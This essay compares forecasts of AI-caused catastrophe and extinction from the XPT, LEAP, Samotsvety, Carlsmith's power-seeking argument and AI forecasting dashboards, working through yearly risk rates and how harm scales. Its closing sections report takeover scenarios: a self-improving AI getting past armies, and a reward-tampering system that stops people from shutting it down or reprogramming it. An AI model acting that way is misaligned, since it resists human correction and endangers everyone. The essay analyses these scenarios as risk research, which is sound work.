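*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a follow-up study by Parry, Williams and colleagues, suggests that the experts' forecast has not risen to 1.5 percent. It surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, and the institute began planning it in August 2025, after the o3 result. Their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 percent. The respondents were not the same group as before, and some may not have heard about the test. But the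 new question also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage, which should have raised the forecast if it had any effect. Perhaps the test alarmed forecasters less once a model had passed it and no epidemic had followed.

### What a laboratory trial did to the forecast

The follow-up was connected to a randomised trial of whether LLMs help beginners with laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, was running the trial. Its 153 participants had eight weeks to try tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, with minimal instructions. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use several LLMs from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

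Parry and colleagues asked their respondents to predict how many beginners would complete all three of the most important tasks:

| Share of beginners completing the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

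The beginners with LLMs did no better than the others, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Respondents had expected LLMs to more than double the success rate. The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. The accuracy ranking of the respondent groups was fairly stable when the researchers resampled their data, but the differences between those groups were not statistically significant.

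Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents forecast the outbreak again, this time knowing the trial's result and one another's predictions. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Most respondents did not change their view of the danger much, even though they had been badly wrong about how much LLMs help beginners. They may have thought that a trial of beginners is weak evidence about trained biologists, who could also misuse AI, or that later models will help more.

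The researchers also asked about hypothetical future trials with newer models. If a quarter of the beginners with LLMs succeeded, compared with 5 percent of those without, the median estimate of the chance of an outbreak was 0.7 percent. If half succeeded, it was 1.3 percent. Few respondents expected results like these. The median forecast was that 7 percent of the LLM group would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11 percent in 2030. The earlier caution applies here too, since the first study's respondents had expected LLMs to need five more years for something they managed within months.

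Individual answers differed far more than these medians. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. The range was much narrower in the second survey, although some of that agreement may have come from respondents seeing other people's numbers.

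Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers about epidemics in the 2025 study, although they had disagreed about AI catastrophe in the XPT. In a forum discussion, *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive wrote that the two groups had been relatively aligned on AI's effect on biological and cyber risks. One possible reason is that the questions concerned the next few years. Another is that epidemics have a history to calculate from, which fits Karger's view that the groups disagree when there is none.

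### A million deaths within one year

In October 2024, seven members of Samotsvety, a small forecasting group, estimated the chance that various calamities would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. They gave AI 9.7 percent, war 23 percent, a natural pandemic 22 percent, and biological weapons 2.2 percent. They gave 21 percent to "the unexpected", meaning anything missing from their list.

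Six of the seven gave a figure for AI. Their answers were 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40 percent. They combined them by a method that gives less weight to high answers than an ordinary average does. First, each probability becomes odds, so that 10 percent is 1 to 9, or 0.111. The six odds are multiplied together, and the sixth root of the result is the group's odds:

(0.0101 × 0.0204 × 0.111 × 0.190 × 0.538 × 0.667)^(1/6) ≈ 0.108

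probability = 0.108 ÷ 1.108 ≈ 9.7 percent

The same six answers have a median of 13 percent and a mean of 17.3 percent. Saeri and colleagues reported means, and their specialists gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years. That is more than twice the Samotsvety forecasters' published figure and about a quarter higher than the mean of their six answers. However, the Samotsvety question allowed ten years and had no monetary threshold as an alternative.

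With so few people, one answer can also change the result a lot. The group's figure would be about 15 percent without the person who said 1 percent, and 7 percent without the one who said 40 percent. One forecaster wrote that they wavered between 0.2 and 20 percent and perhaps needed to poll themselves and take the geometric mean. That would give 2 percent, which is one of the six answers.

Another forecaster's comment shows how someone could reach 40 percent. This person gave superintelligence a 40 percent chance of arriving within ten years. If it arrived, AI would have a 70 percent chance of causing a million deaths. If it did not, the chance was 20 percent:

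(0.4 × 70 percent) + (0.6 × 20 percent) = 40 percent

Superintelligence accounts for 28 of the 40 points. The other 12 come from scenarios where armies or criminals use less capable AI. The forecaster assumed that wars fought with AI would count, but a colleague wrote that they weren't sure.

The overlap with war is a serious weakness in the AI figure. The group let one event count under every heading that fitted, so a third world war in which somebody used an AI-designed germ would count as war, as AI and as a biological weapon. A comment on the war question gives superintelligence the same 40 percent, and its estimates imply about a 39 percent chance of a million deaths from war. If it came from the same person, much of that person's worry about AI was also worry about war. Biological weapons can't account for much of the AI figure, because an AI-designed epidemic would also have counted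 towards the 2.2 percent for biological weapons.

The Samotsvety forecasters' estimates for human-caused disease look high beside the institute's. If the experts' 0.3 percent applied to each of ten years, the total would be about 3 percent for an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The Samotsvety forecasters gave 2.2 percent to biological weapons and 2.4 percent to unintended biological and chemical disasters, or as much as 4.6 percent together, for a threshold of a million deaths. The comparison is loose because three people answered each of those questions and the second also covers failed drugs and contaminated food.

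Samotsvety's 10 percent for AI matches the median that Oxford conference participants gave in 2008 for a million deaths from superintelligent AI, but the Oxford participants were forecasting to 2100. Spread evenly over the forecast periods, the Oxford figure is about 0.11 percent a year and the Samotsvety figure is about 1 percent a year. The newer question also used a broader definition of AI and required the deaths to fall within a single year.

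*probability of ai caused disaster* reports an even higher estimate from users of Manifold, a prediction market website. They gave a 32 percent chance that AI would cause a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage before 2030, which was higher than their estimate for an AI disaster killing 100,000 people before 2029. The post attributes the difference to the question also counting financial damage and deliberate misuse. But 100 billion dollars of damage was also enough to qualify as a harm event in LEAP, and the LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 16 percent chance of one by the end of 2031. So the Manifold users must also have been more pessimistic than the LEAP experts, or have read the question more loosely.

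### A trillion dollars of damage

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considered whether AI systems would gain power over humanity against their makers' intentions before 2070. He focused on systems that can plan, understand their place in the world, and outperform people at important tasks. He split the argument into six premises, one of which involves a trillion dollars of damage, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true.

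The first four premises lead to the trillion dollars:

1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable (65 percent).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that together do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 percent).

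0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 13.5 percent

The last two premises, that this permanently disempowers humanity and that such an outcome is an existential catastrophe, lower the overall probability to about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Superforecasters who reviewed the argument in 2023 thought the overall risk was lower than he did.

The 13.5 percent is one person's estimate, and it depends heavily on the third premise, which is the hardest to judge. Someone who gave that premise 10 percent but otherwise agreed with Carlsmith would reach 3.4 percent. The figure also excludes most of what the other studies count, such as a terrorist's AI-designed epidemic that does several trillion dollars of damage without any AI system seeking power. The damage premise covers total damage across systems, and all of that damage might come during a takeover, so the premise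 does not imply that a smaller disaster would come first.

### Harm as bad as a nuclear war

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* reports a survey that Julian Michael and colleagues ran in the summer of 2022 among researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models. Of the 327 respondents who had published regularly in the field, 36 percent agreed or weakly agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

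This figure is the share of respondents who agreed, and it can't be converted into a probability. A researcher who put the chance at 1 percent might agree because they consider that plausible enough to worry about. Another who put it at 5 percent might disagree because they take "plausible" to mean something like "quite likely". A survey in which everyone gave 2 percent could produce almost any level of agreement.

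Respondents must also have had different disasters in mind, since estimates of the deaths in a full nuclear war run from hundreds of millions to billions. And "decisions made by AI" seems to exclude a disaster in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. The survey still shows that more than a third of respondents took the possibility of catastrophe seriously some months before the release of ChatGPT. They worked on language technology in general, and the researchers had not picked them for an interest in catastrophes.

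### AI models as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* on 11 September 2026. The dashboard shows AI models' forecasts for several sizes of loss. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits new probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources.

The columnist Tim Harford wrote in the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that the losses run from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The threshold of 100,000 deaths falls within that range. If damage per death is the same as at that threshold, a thousand deaths would correspond to 2.2 billion dollars, so Harford's billion pounds may be a rounded figure.

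| More than a tenth of humanity dies | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Because of AI, according to the AI models | under 0.5% | under 5% |
| Because of AI, according to LEAP's median expert | 0.3% | 2% |
| From any cause, according to the AI models | – | 8.5% |

The models' 8.5 percent for any cause by 2050 is close to the 9 percent that the XPT's median superforecaster gave in 2022 for the period to 2100. The models' forecasts therefore imply about as much risk over 24 years as the superforecasters' did over 78.

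A ladder like this has an advantage over all the studies above, because the same forecasters answer about every size of loss at the same time and under similar definitions. Readers can see how much rarer a disaster becomes as its threshold rises without comparing answers from different groups, such as virologists and Manifold users. Models can also answer long lists of questions without fatigue, whereas the Samotsvety forecasters gave shorter answers towards the end of their list and never reached nuclear war. According to Astral Codex Ten, hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

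The argument for trusting the answers relies on ForecastBench, a test in which AI models and people predict the same events. The institute reports that the best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy on it. Its questions resolve soon, and nobody can yet check whether the skill of either the models or the superforecasters extends to 2050.

The models read the web before they answer, so they may well find the LEAP and XPT results and adjust towards them. That would partly explain their rough agreement with LEAP's experts. The four models whose median the dashboard reports have also probably learned from much the same text and may make the same mistakes, so the median is less reliable than it looks.

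Astral Codex Ten reports that the best AI forecasters, like the best human ones, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In one recent miss, they had given only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem within the year. Some experts reply that a 5 percent event should happen one time in twenty, and that the misses all reflect a single surprise about AI. Others suspect the method, because forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which would fail where the past is a poor guide. If AI forecasters expect capable AI too late, they probably also underestimate the damage it will do.

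AIRO also publishes conditional forecasts of how the danger would change if AI progressed faster or slower than expected. About a year before the Astral Codex Ten post, the institute tested models on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Its researchers expect gradual improvement and are looking for a way to measure it. One of their methods uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, then compare the effect of the change with the model's prediction.

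Telling a model to assume faster progress does not solve the problem. The institute's researchers told Astral Codex Ten that a model instructed to adopt the views of people who expect superhuman AI soon just raises all its AI-related estimates, without really working out what those views imply.

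## When do forecasters expect an AI catastrophe to come?

Human forecasts of disaster also depend on how soon people expect AI to become very capable. The XPT's organisers asked each participant for three cumulative probabilities, for 2030, 2050 and 2100, so the figure for 2100 includes the danger before 2050. Hadshar gives these medians:

| XPT, 2022 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Share of the 2100 figure that falls before the end of 2050 |
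|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 34% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 42% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 8% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 37% |

The last column divides one median by another, so it is only a rough guide to what members of each group think. If the yearly risk stayed constant from late 2022 through 2100, about 36 percent of the total would fall by the end of 2050, since that period covers 28 of the 78 years. Three of the rows are close to that share, but in the superforecasters' extinction forecast, 92 percent of the risk falls after 2050.

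Part of the reason is probably that they expected the first very advanced system fourteen years later than the AI experts did. Anyone who thinks only such a system could kill nearly everybody will expect little risk of extinction before it exists. Weaker systems might cause a catastrophe before then, for example by helping somebody release a pathogen.

Nuclear war makes a useful comparison because the weapons already exist. The median superforecaster gave nuclear catastrophe a 0.5 percent chance by 2030, 50 times the figure for AI, and a 1.83 percent chance by 2050, two and a half times the figure for AI. Superforecasters thought nuclear war ten times as likely as AI to cause human extinction by 2030 (0.001 percent versus 0.0001 percent), but they thought AI three times as likely as nuclear war to do so by 2050 (0.03 percent versus 0.01 percent).

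### Turning a total into a yearly chance

The periods between the three dates differ in length, so a yearly chance shows more directly than the totals when the danger is greatest. Calculating it takes three steps, illustrated below with the AI experts' forecasts of a catastrophe between the end of 2030 and the end of 2050.

First, subtract the earlier total from the later one. This gives the chance that the first AI catastrophe comes within the period:

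5 percent − 0.35 percent = 4.65 percent

Next, divide by the chance that no catastrophe has happened before the period starts, which is 99.65 percent:

4.65 ÷ 99.65 = 4.67 percent

Finally, find the constant yearly chance that would add up to 4.67 percent over 20 years. The chance of getting through all 20 years is 95.33 percent, so the chance of getting through one is the twentieth root of that:

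1 − 0.9533^(1/20) = 0.24 percent a year

Because these probabilities are small, dividing 4.65 by 20 gives almost the same answer. The table uses the method for all four rows and counts the first period as eight years, starting when the tournament ended in October 2022.

| Chance per year | To the end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
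| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |

Both groups therefore put the most dangerous years for an AI catastrophe between 2031 and 2050. The superforecasters' average yearly probability of one is nearly 30 times as high in that period as before it, though the forecasters presumably imagined a gradual rise through the 2020s and 2030s.

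The yearly danger falls after 2050, even though AI should be more capable than ever by then. One reason could be that forecasters expect the greatest danger around the time very capable AI first arrives, when people have had the least practice in controlling it. If people get through those years, they will probably have learned something about how to control it. The figure for 2051 to 2100 is also an average over fifty years, so forecasters could expect a peak in the 2050s followed by a long decline.

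The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts placed the risk of a catastrophe later. The 16 top-scoring superforecasters gave median probabilities of 0.001 percent by 2030, 0.46 percent by 2050 and 1.82 percent by 2100, which puts 25 percent of the risk through 2100 before the end of 2050. The top-scoring AI experts gave medians of 0.03, 0.5 and 3 percent, which puts 17 percent of the risk before the end of 2050, compared with 42 percent for all the AI experts. Because there were only five of these top-scoring experts, each of their medians is one person's answer.

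Their extinction forecasts were lower still. The top superforecasters gave 0.0001 percent by 2030 and 0.002 percent by 2050. The five experts gave 0.0003 percent by 2030, 0.08 percent by 2050 and 0.24 percent by 2100.

### How much the 2030 figures can bear

The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2030 at 0.0001 percent, or one in a million over eight years. Few people have practice distinguishing a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-ten-million chance. A reader commenting under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noticed that the lowest answer to this question was exactly zero at every stage of the tournament, and wondered whether the software had rounded a tiny number. If it hadn't, at least one superforecaster claimed to be certain that AI would not cause extinction within eight years, and nobody can be certain of that.

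A zero at the bottom of the list doesn't change the median, but it suggests that some participants used the smallest numbers to mean "no" rather than working them out. The figures for 2030 are best read as showing that superforecasters thought extinction extremely unlikely by then. They don't support a precise ratio, such as the 200-fold gap between the superforecasters' 0.0001 percent and the AI experts' 0.02 percent.

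### Beyond 2100

Part of the disagreement about whether AI will destroy humanity is about timing. The survey after the XPT asked participants to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070 and estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. The superforecasters' median rose from 1 percent for 2100 to 3 percent for 2200, and the AI experts' from 6 to 7 percent. So the superforecasters put two-thirds of the risk in the twenty-second century, at least thirty years after the technology arrives, while the experts put only a seventh of it there. The question covered extinction from any cause, however, so some of the increase may reflect risks other than AI.

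The adversarial collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters in April and May 2023 also produced forecasts for the next thousand years. The two sides were far apart on the danger by 2100, but Rosenberg and colleagues report that over the longer period the worried group gave a wider set of bad outcomes a 40 percent chance and the sceptics gave it 30 percent. The sceptics' figure for 2100 was 0.12 percent. The wider definition accounts for some of the increase, so nobody can say how much of their 30 percent is extinction. There is also no evidence that people can forecast a thousand years ahead. The sceptics evidently did see danger in AI, but expected it to take much longer to arrive.

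### The 2026 panel's dates

LEAP's ninth wave covered the same size of disaster as the XPT. The institute's summary of the wave gives the experts' forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress but not their unconditional medians. Those medians come from a Bloomberg article, which the Greek news site Insider.gr relayed in September 2026.

| AI catastrophe, LEAP's ninth wave | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
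|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, assuming slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, assuming rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A translated news report is a weak source for numbers this small, since one misplaced decimal point would change the findings. The experts' figures can at least be checked against the institute's own. A consistent person's overall forecast is a weighted average of their forecasts for each speed of progress, so it must lie between the slow-progress and rapid-progress figures. The experts' overall forecast does so at all three dates.

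The comparison also shows how much weight the experts seem to have given to rapid progress. If slow and rapid were the only possibilities, the weight on rapid progress that produces the 2030 figure would be:

(0.3 − 0.08) ÷ (1 − 0.08) = 24 percent

The same sum gives 25 percent for 2050 and 38 percent for 2100. An earlier LEAP result is close to the first two figures. According to corrected wording that a commenter quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to say in 2030 that AI most closely resembled the rapid scenario. That is not a probability of rapid progress, and the sum ignores the moderate scenario, which LEAP also used. Still, the numbers agree about as well as could be expected, which makes a copying error less likely.

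By this rough calculation, rapid progress accounts for 0.24 of the 0.3 percentage points of risk that experts saw by 2030, or about four-fifths. Someone who thought slow and rapid progress equally likely, but otherwise agreed with the experts, would put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.54 percent by 2030, 3 percent by 2050 and 6 percent by 2100.

### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute describes a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Its headline finding is that a catastrophe is about five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, both by 2050 and by 2100. The experts' estimate for 2030 is more than 12 times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one.

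The timing changes too. The yearly chances below use the same method as before, counting four and a half years from the survey to the end of 2030.

| AI catastrophe, experts' chance per year | To the end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| Rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

If progress is slow, forecasters expect the danger to more than double after 2030 and fall back after 2050. If progress is rapid, they expect it to start at its highest level and stay there until 2050. This is what one would expect if they link the danger to the arrival of very capable AI, which the rapid scenario puts before 2030.

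The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, yet the fivefold gap in risk lasts until 2100. It persists even though AI could still overtake people in the 2040s in a world of slow progress. In their written answers, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt, which may be one reason the gap lasts. Panellists may also have taken slow progress in the 2020s as a sign that very capable AI would arrive late or never. The medians are consistent with both explanations, but only the first implies that deliberately slowing AI down would make people safer.

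Most of the extra danger in the rapid scenario comes from AI itself. If progress is rapid, the median expert gave a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10 percent chance of one caused by AI. AI's median share of the total was 67 percent with rapid progress and roughly 30 percent with slow. If the 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe under slow progress is about 30 percent of the total, that total is near 7 percent. Moving from slow to rapid progress would then add about 8 points to both the total and AI's part, so the panellists seem to have expected the other dangers to stay about the same.

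Individual forecasts can be far from these medians. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in September that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 percent. LEAP's median expert gave a 2 percent chance to a much smaller disaster over 24 years.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

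The two surveys, four years apart, used the same size of disaster and the same dates:

| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2026 | Experts, 2022 | Experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 0.73% | 0.88% | 5% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% | 12% | 5% |

The superforecasters' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose tenfold, and the experts' estimate for 2100 fell by more than half. Because the 2026 forecasts for 2030 covered only four and a half years, the superforecasters' estimate per year rose even more, from about 0.001 to 0.022 percent, or roughly 18 times. The experts' estimate per year also rose, from 0.044 to 0.067 percent, although their total for 2030 fell slightly.

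None of this shows directly that anyone changed their mind, because the institute has not published the same people's answers to both surveys. The experts differed most between the surveys. The XPT's 30 AI experts had volunteered for months of argument about threats to humanity, while LEAP's much larger and more varied panel had not.

The speed of progress doesn't seem to explain the fall in the experts' figures. In the XPT, the AI experts' median date for very advanced AI was 2046. In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert expected most panellists to agree by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists, if they ever do so this century. The definitions differ, but the dates are only four years apart. When LEAP's experts assumed an extreme scenario of rapid progress, they gave figures of 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100, close to those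 the XPT's AI experts gave without that assumption.

Events since 2022 would also have pushed forecasts up. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, both groups in the XPT underestimated AI progress on the questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. People who learn that a technology is advancing faster than they expected don't usually cut their estimate of its danger by more than half. The change of panel is therefore the most likely reason the experts' forecast fell from 12 to 5 percent.

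Some of the rise in the superforecasters' estimates probably reflects a real change in their views. They come from the same small community in both surveys, and the four years between the surveys included the release of ChatGPT and the AI developments that followed. Their expected date for very advanced AI also moved earlier, from 2060 in the XPT to 2047 in LEAP's eighth wave, although the surveys again used different definitions. An earlier arrival should raise the danger before 2030 by a larger factor than the danger over the whole century, and their estimates fit this pattern.

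The size of the rise is much less certain. It is 0.09 percentage points, which could result from a few people answering 0.1 percent where others answered 0.01 percent. Within the XPT, the superforecasters' median for 2030 was 0.01 percent for the whole group and 0.001 percent for the top-scoring fifth, so changing which superforecasters answer can change the median tenfold without anybody revising a forecast.

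The question's wording and the forecasting format also changed. XPT forecasters were asked whether AI would cause the deaths, and a LEAP panellist who took the newer question to cover any AI-related catastrophe would give a higher number. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction halved during the XPT's months of discussion, which LEAP did not have. If discussion lowers experts' forecasts, LEAP's shorter format should have produced higher numbers, so it can't explain the fall either.

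The superforecasters' forecast for the whole century barely changed, from 2.13 to 2.4 percent. The experts' figure for 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters' in 2022 and about twice as high in 2026. The gap narrowed almost entirely because the 2026 figure came from a different set of experts. Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion in the XPT changed neither group's forecasts much.

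LEAP can follow individuals over time, which would settle the matter. The institute has already compared the same panellists' answers in the first and eighth waves to a question about how important a technology AI will be. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the likeliest answer rose from 38 to 53 percent, and superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". But panellists could expect AI to matter more without expecting it to kill more people. Asking the ninth wave's panellists the catastrophe question again would show whether one expectation leads to the other.

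## How does each group expect harm to grow from small to large?

LEAP and the XPT both included questions about 2050, so that date allows the fullest comparison of small disasters, catastrophes and extinction. LEAP's ninth wave, in 2026, covered small disasters and catastrophes, and the XPT, in 2022, covered catastrophes and extinction. The LEAP medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute and Insider.gr, and the XPT medians come from Hadshar.

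| AI disaster by the end of 2050 | Study | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) | LEAP, 2026 | 70% | 62% |
| AI catastrophe (more than 10 percent of people die within five years) | LEAP, 2026 | 0.88% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe | XPT, 2022 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | XPT, 2022 | 0.03% | 1.1% |

A disaster that meets the larger threshold also meets the smaller one, since the population could not fall from eight billion to 5,000 by 2050 without losing more than a tenth of its people in some five-year period. Dividing each median forecast by the median for the smaller disaster therefore gives a rough probability that the smaller disaster would grow into the larger one.

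| Step, by the end of 2050 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Harm event to catastrophe, both from LEAP | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Catastrophe to extinction, both from the XPT | 4.1% | 22% |
| Catastrophe (LEAP) to extinction (XPT) | 3.4% | 55% |

Superforecasters gave a harm event a slightly higher chance than the experts did, but gave everything larger a lower chance. The superforecasters' probabilities fall steeply as the harm grows, while the experts' fall less at each step. The difference is greatest at the last step, from catastrophe to extinction. In the XPT, the chance that an AI catastrophe before 2050 ends in extinction is about five times as high under the AI experts' medians as under the superforecasters'.

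Both groups expect small disasters to be more common than large ones, but still infrequent. If small disasters happened at random, an average of one every twenty years would produce the superforecasters' 70 percent forecast, and one every twenty-five years would produce the experts' 62 percent.

### Joining two studies

The 55 percent in the last row is misleading because it combines forecasts from two different groups. It divides the 1.1 percent chance of extinction given by the XPT's AI experts by the 2 percent chance of catastrophe given by LEAP's larger and less worried panel. This makes it look as though experts think more than half of all AI catastrophes would kill nearly everyone. The XPT's AI experts gave a catastrophe a 5 percent chance, which implies that 22 percent of catastrophes would lead to extinction. If LEAP's experts agreed with that 22 percent, they would put AI extinction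 by 2050 at about 0.44 percent.

The two studies are more consistent for superforecasters, whose median forecasts for a catastrophe were similar in both years. Their last step is 4.1 percent using the 2022 figure and 3.4 percent using the 2026 one.

It is safer to calculate each step within one study and then multiply. For superforecasters, 1.3 percent of 4.1 percent is about 0.05 percent, so they expect extinction in roughly one in 1,900 futures with a harm event. For experts, the figure is 0.7 percent, or one in 140.

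### The last tenfold increase

The two steps cover very different distances. Going from fifty deaths to 800 million takes a little over seven tenfold increases in the death toll, while going from 800 million to nearly everyone takes one. If the probability fell evenly over the first stretch, the share that survived each tenfold increase would be:

superforecasters = 0.0126^(1/7.2) = 54 percent

experts = 0.0323^(1/7.2) = 62 percent

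Over the last tenfold increase in harm, the forecast probability falls to 4 percent of its previous value for superforecasters and to 22 percent for the AI experts. Both groups therefore treat killing almost everyone as much harder than simply continuing to kill many people. The experts' probability also falls steeply, though less so than the superforecasters'.

The even fall is an assumption, because neither study collected forecasts for sizes in between. Under that assumption, the chance of an AI disaster with a million deaths by 2050 would be about 5 percent for superforecasters and 8 percent for experts. The Samotsvety forecasters gave 9.7 percent for only ten years, so the real curve may stay higher at smaller sizes and drop more sharply at larger ones.

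Superforecasters, the more sceptical group, agree that an AI catastrophe is more likely to lead to extinction than most other kinds, but they dispute how much more likely. Their medians for 2100 imply an 18 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction, compared with 9 percent for asteroids and other causes outside human control, 2 percent for nuclear war, about 1 percent for engineered pathogens and 0.2 percent for natural pathogens. This chance was also unusually high for AI in the 2008 Oxford survey.

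### The gap narrows after 2050

The XPT's medians give the same step for each of its three dates:

| Catastrophe to extinction, XPT | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |

The figures for 2030 come from tiny probabilities, so they deserve little weight. Between 2050 and 2100, the superforecasters' median for extinction more than quadruples as a share of their median for catastrophe, and that share comes close to the experts'. Over the same period, the superforecasters' median rises by 1.40 percentage points for catastrophe and 0.35 for extinction, while the AI experts' medians rise by 7 and 1.9 points. In both groups, the rise for extinction is about a quarter of the rise for catastrophe.

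superforecasters = 0.35 ÷ 1.40 = 25 percent

AI experts = 1.9 ÷ 7 = 27 percent

On this rough measure, the groups nearly agree about how an AI catastrophe later in the century would develop, though they differ by a factor of five on how likely one is. The near match may be partly luck, because subtracting medians is unreliable and an extinction after 2050 could follow a catastrophe before that year.

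The steps also nearly match among the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts, but they are much lower. For 2050 to 2100, the medians of the 16 top-scoring superforecasters and the five top-scoring AI experts both imply a step of about 6 percent. These groups are small, but their forecasts suggest that superforecasters are not the only ones who expect a steep fall.

### Reasons to expect a steep fall

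Small and large disasters have different causes, which partly explains the first step. LEAP's panellists linked harm events mainly to infrastructure errors and cyberattacks. But according to Insider.gr, when they explained how AI could kill a tenth of humanity, they named engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation and an uncontrollable AI. A faulty train-control system can kill fifty people, but not 800 million. Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger risks from smaller losses, which people can observe, but we would learn little about pathogens from train crashes.

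Many of the steps towards mass death also depend on people. One of LEAP's more optimistic panellists wrote that the most plausible routes to losses on that scale would probably involve human decisions, even if AI played a supporting role. Creating and spreading a new pathogen takes laboratory experiments, manufacture and release as well as knowledge, and one XPT team doubted that an AI could manage the practical steps without the cooperation of the people it meant to kill. Other XPT participants expected governments to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

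Suppose AI has a 50 percent chance of designing a suitable germ, somebody then has a 20 percent chance of making it, a 50 percent chance of releasing it, and the germ has a 25 percent chance of outrunning the response:

0.50 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 1.25 percent

None of these invented numbers is very low, but their product is close to the superforecasters' 1.3 percent step. Multiplying them understates the danger if several routes lead to the same outcome, or if a world that fails at one stage is likely to fail at the next.

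XPT participants also expected resistance. One team argued that an AI would need time to take over chip factories, mines and robot production, and that the armed forces of several nuclear powers would use that time to stop it. Another noted that AI could help the defence, for example by speeding up vaccine development, although a vaccine would still arrive some time after the germ.

Causing extinction would also require reaching people in remote places. One XPT team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and some ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples who need nothing from the rest of the world. The question's threshold was 5,000 survivors, so the survival of either group could be enough to prevent extinction. Another team thought that even an AI trying to turn the whole world into paperclips would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for raw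 material. A third compared remote tribes to raccoons, which people have no reason to wipe out because raccoons don't threaten them.

### Reasons to expect a flatter tail

The more worried participants instead imagined a disaster in which the AI itself does the killing and keeps getting better at it. They argued that an advanced system could improve itself and invent technologies nobody has thought of yet, so today's logistics are a poor guide to what it could do. A system that had already killed 800 million people would have shown that it could get past armies and governments.

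An AI that had killed a tenth of humanity would also have a motive to continue. One XPT team's AI expert described a system that tampers with its own reward, the signal its training taught it to pursue. The system would expect people to try to shut it down or reprogram it, and could protect its reward only by stopping them. After a catastrophe, billions of survivors would know what had attacked them and have every reason to destroy it, so stopping there would be the most dangerous choice for the system.

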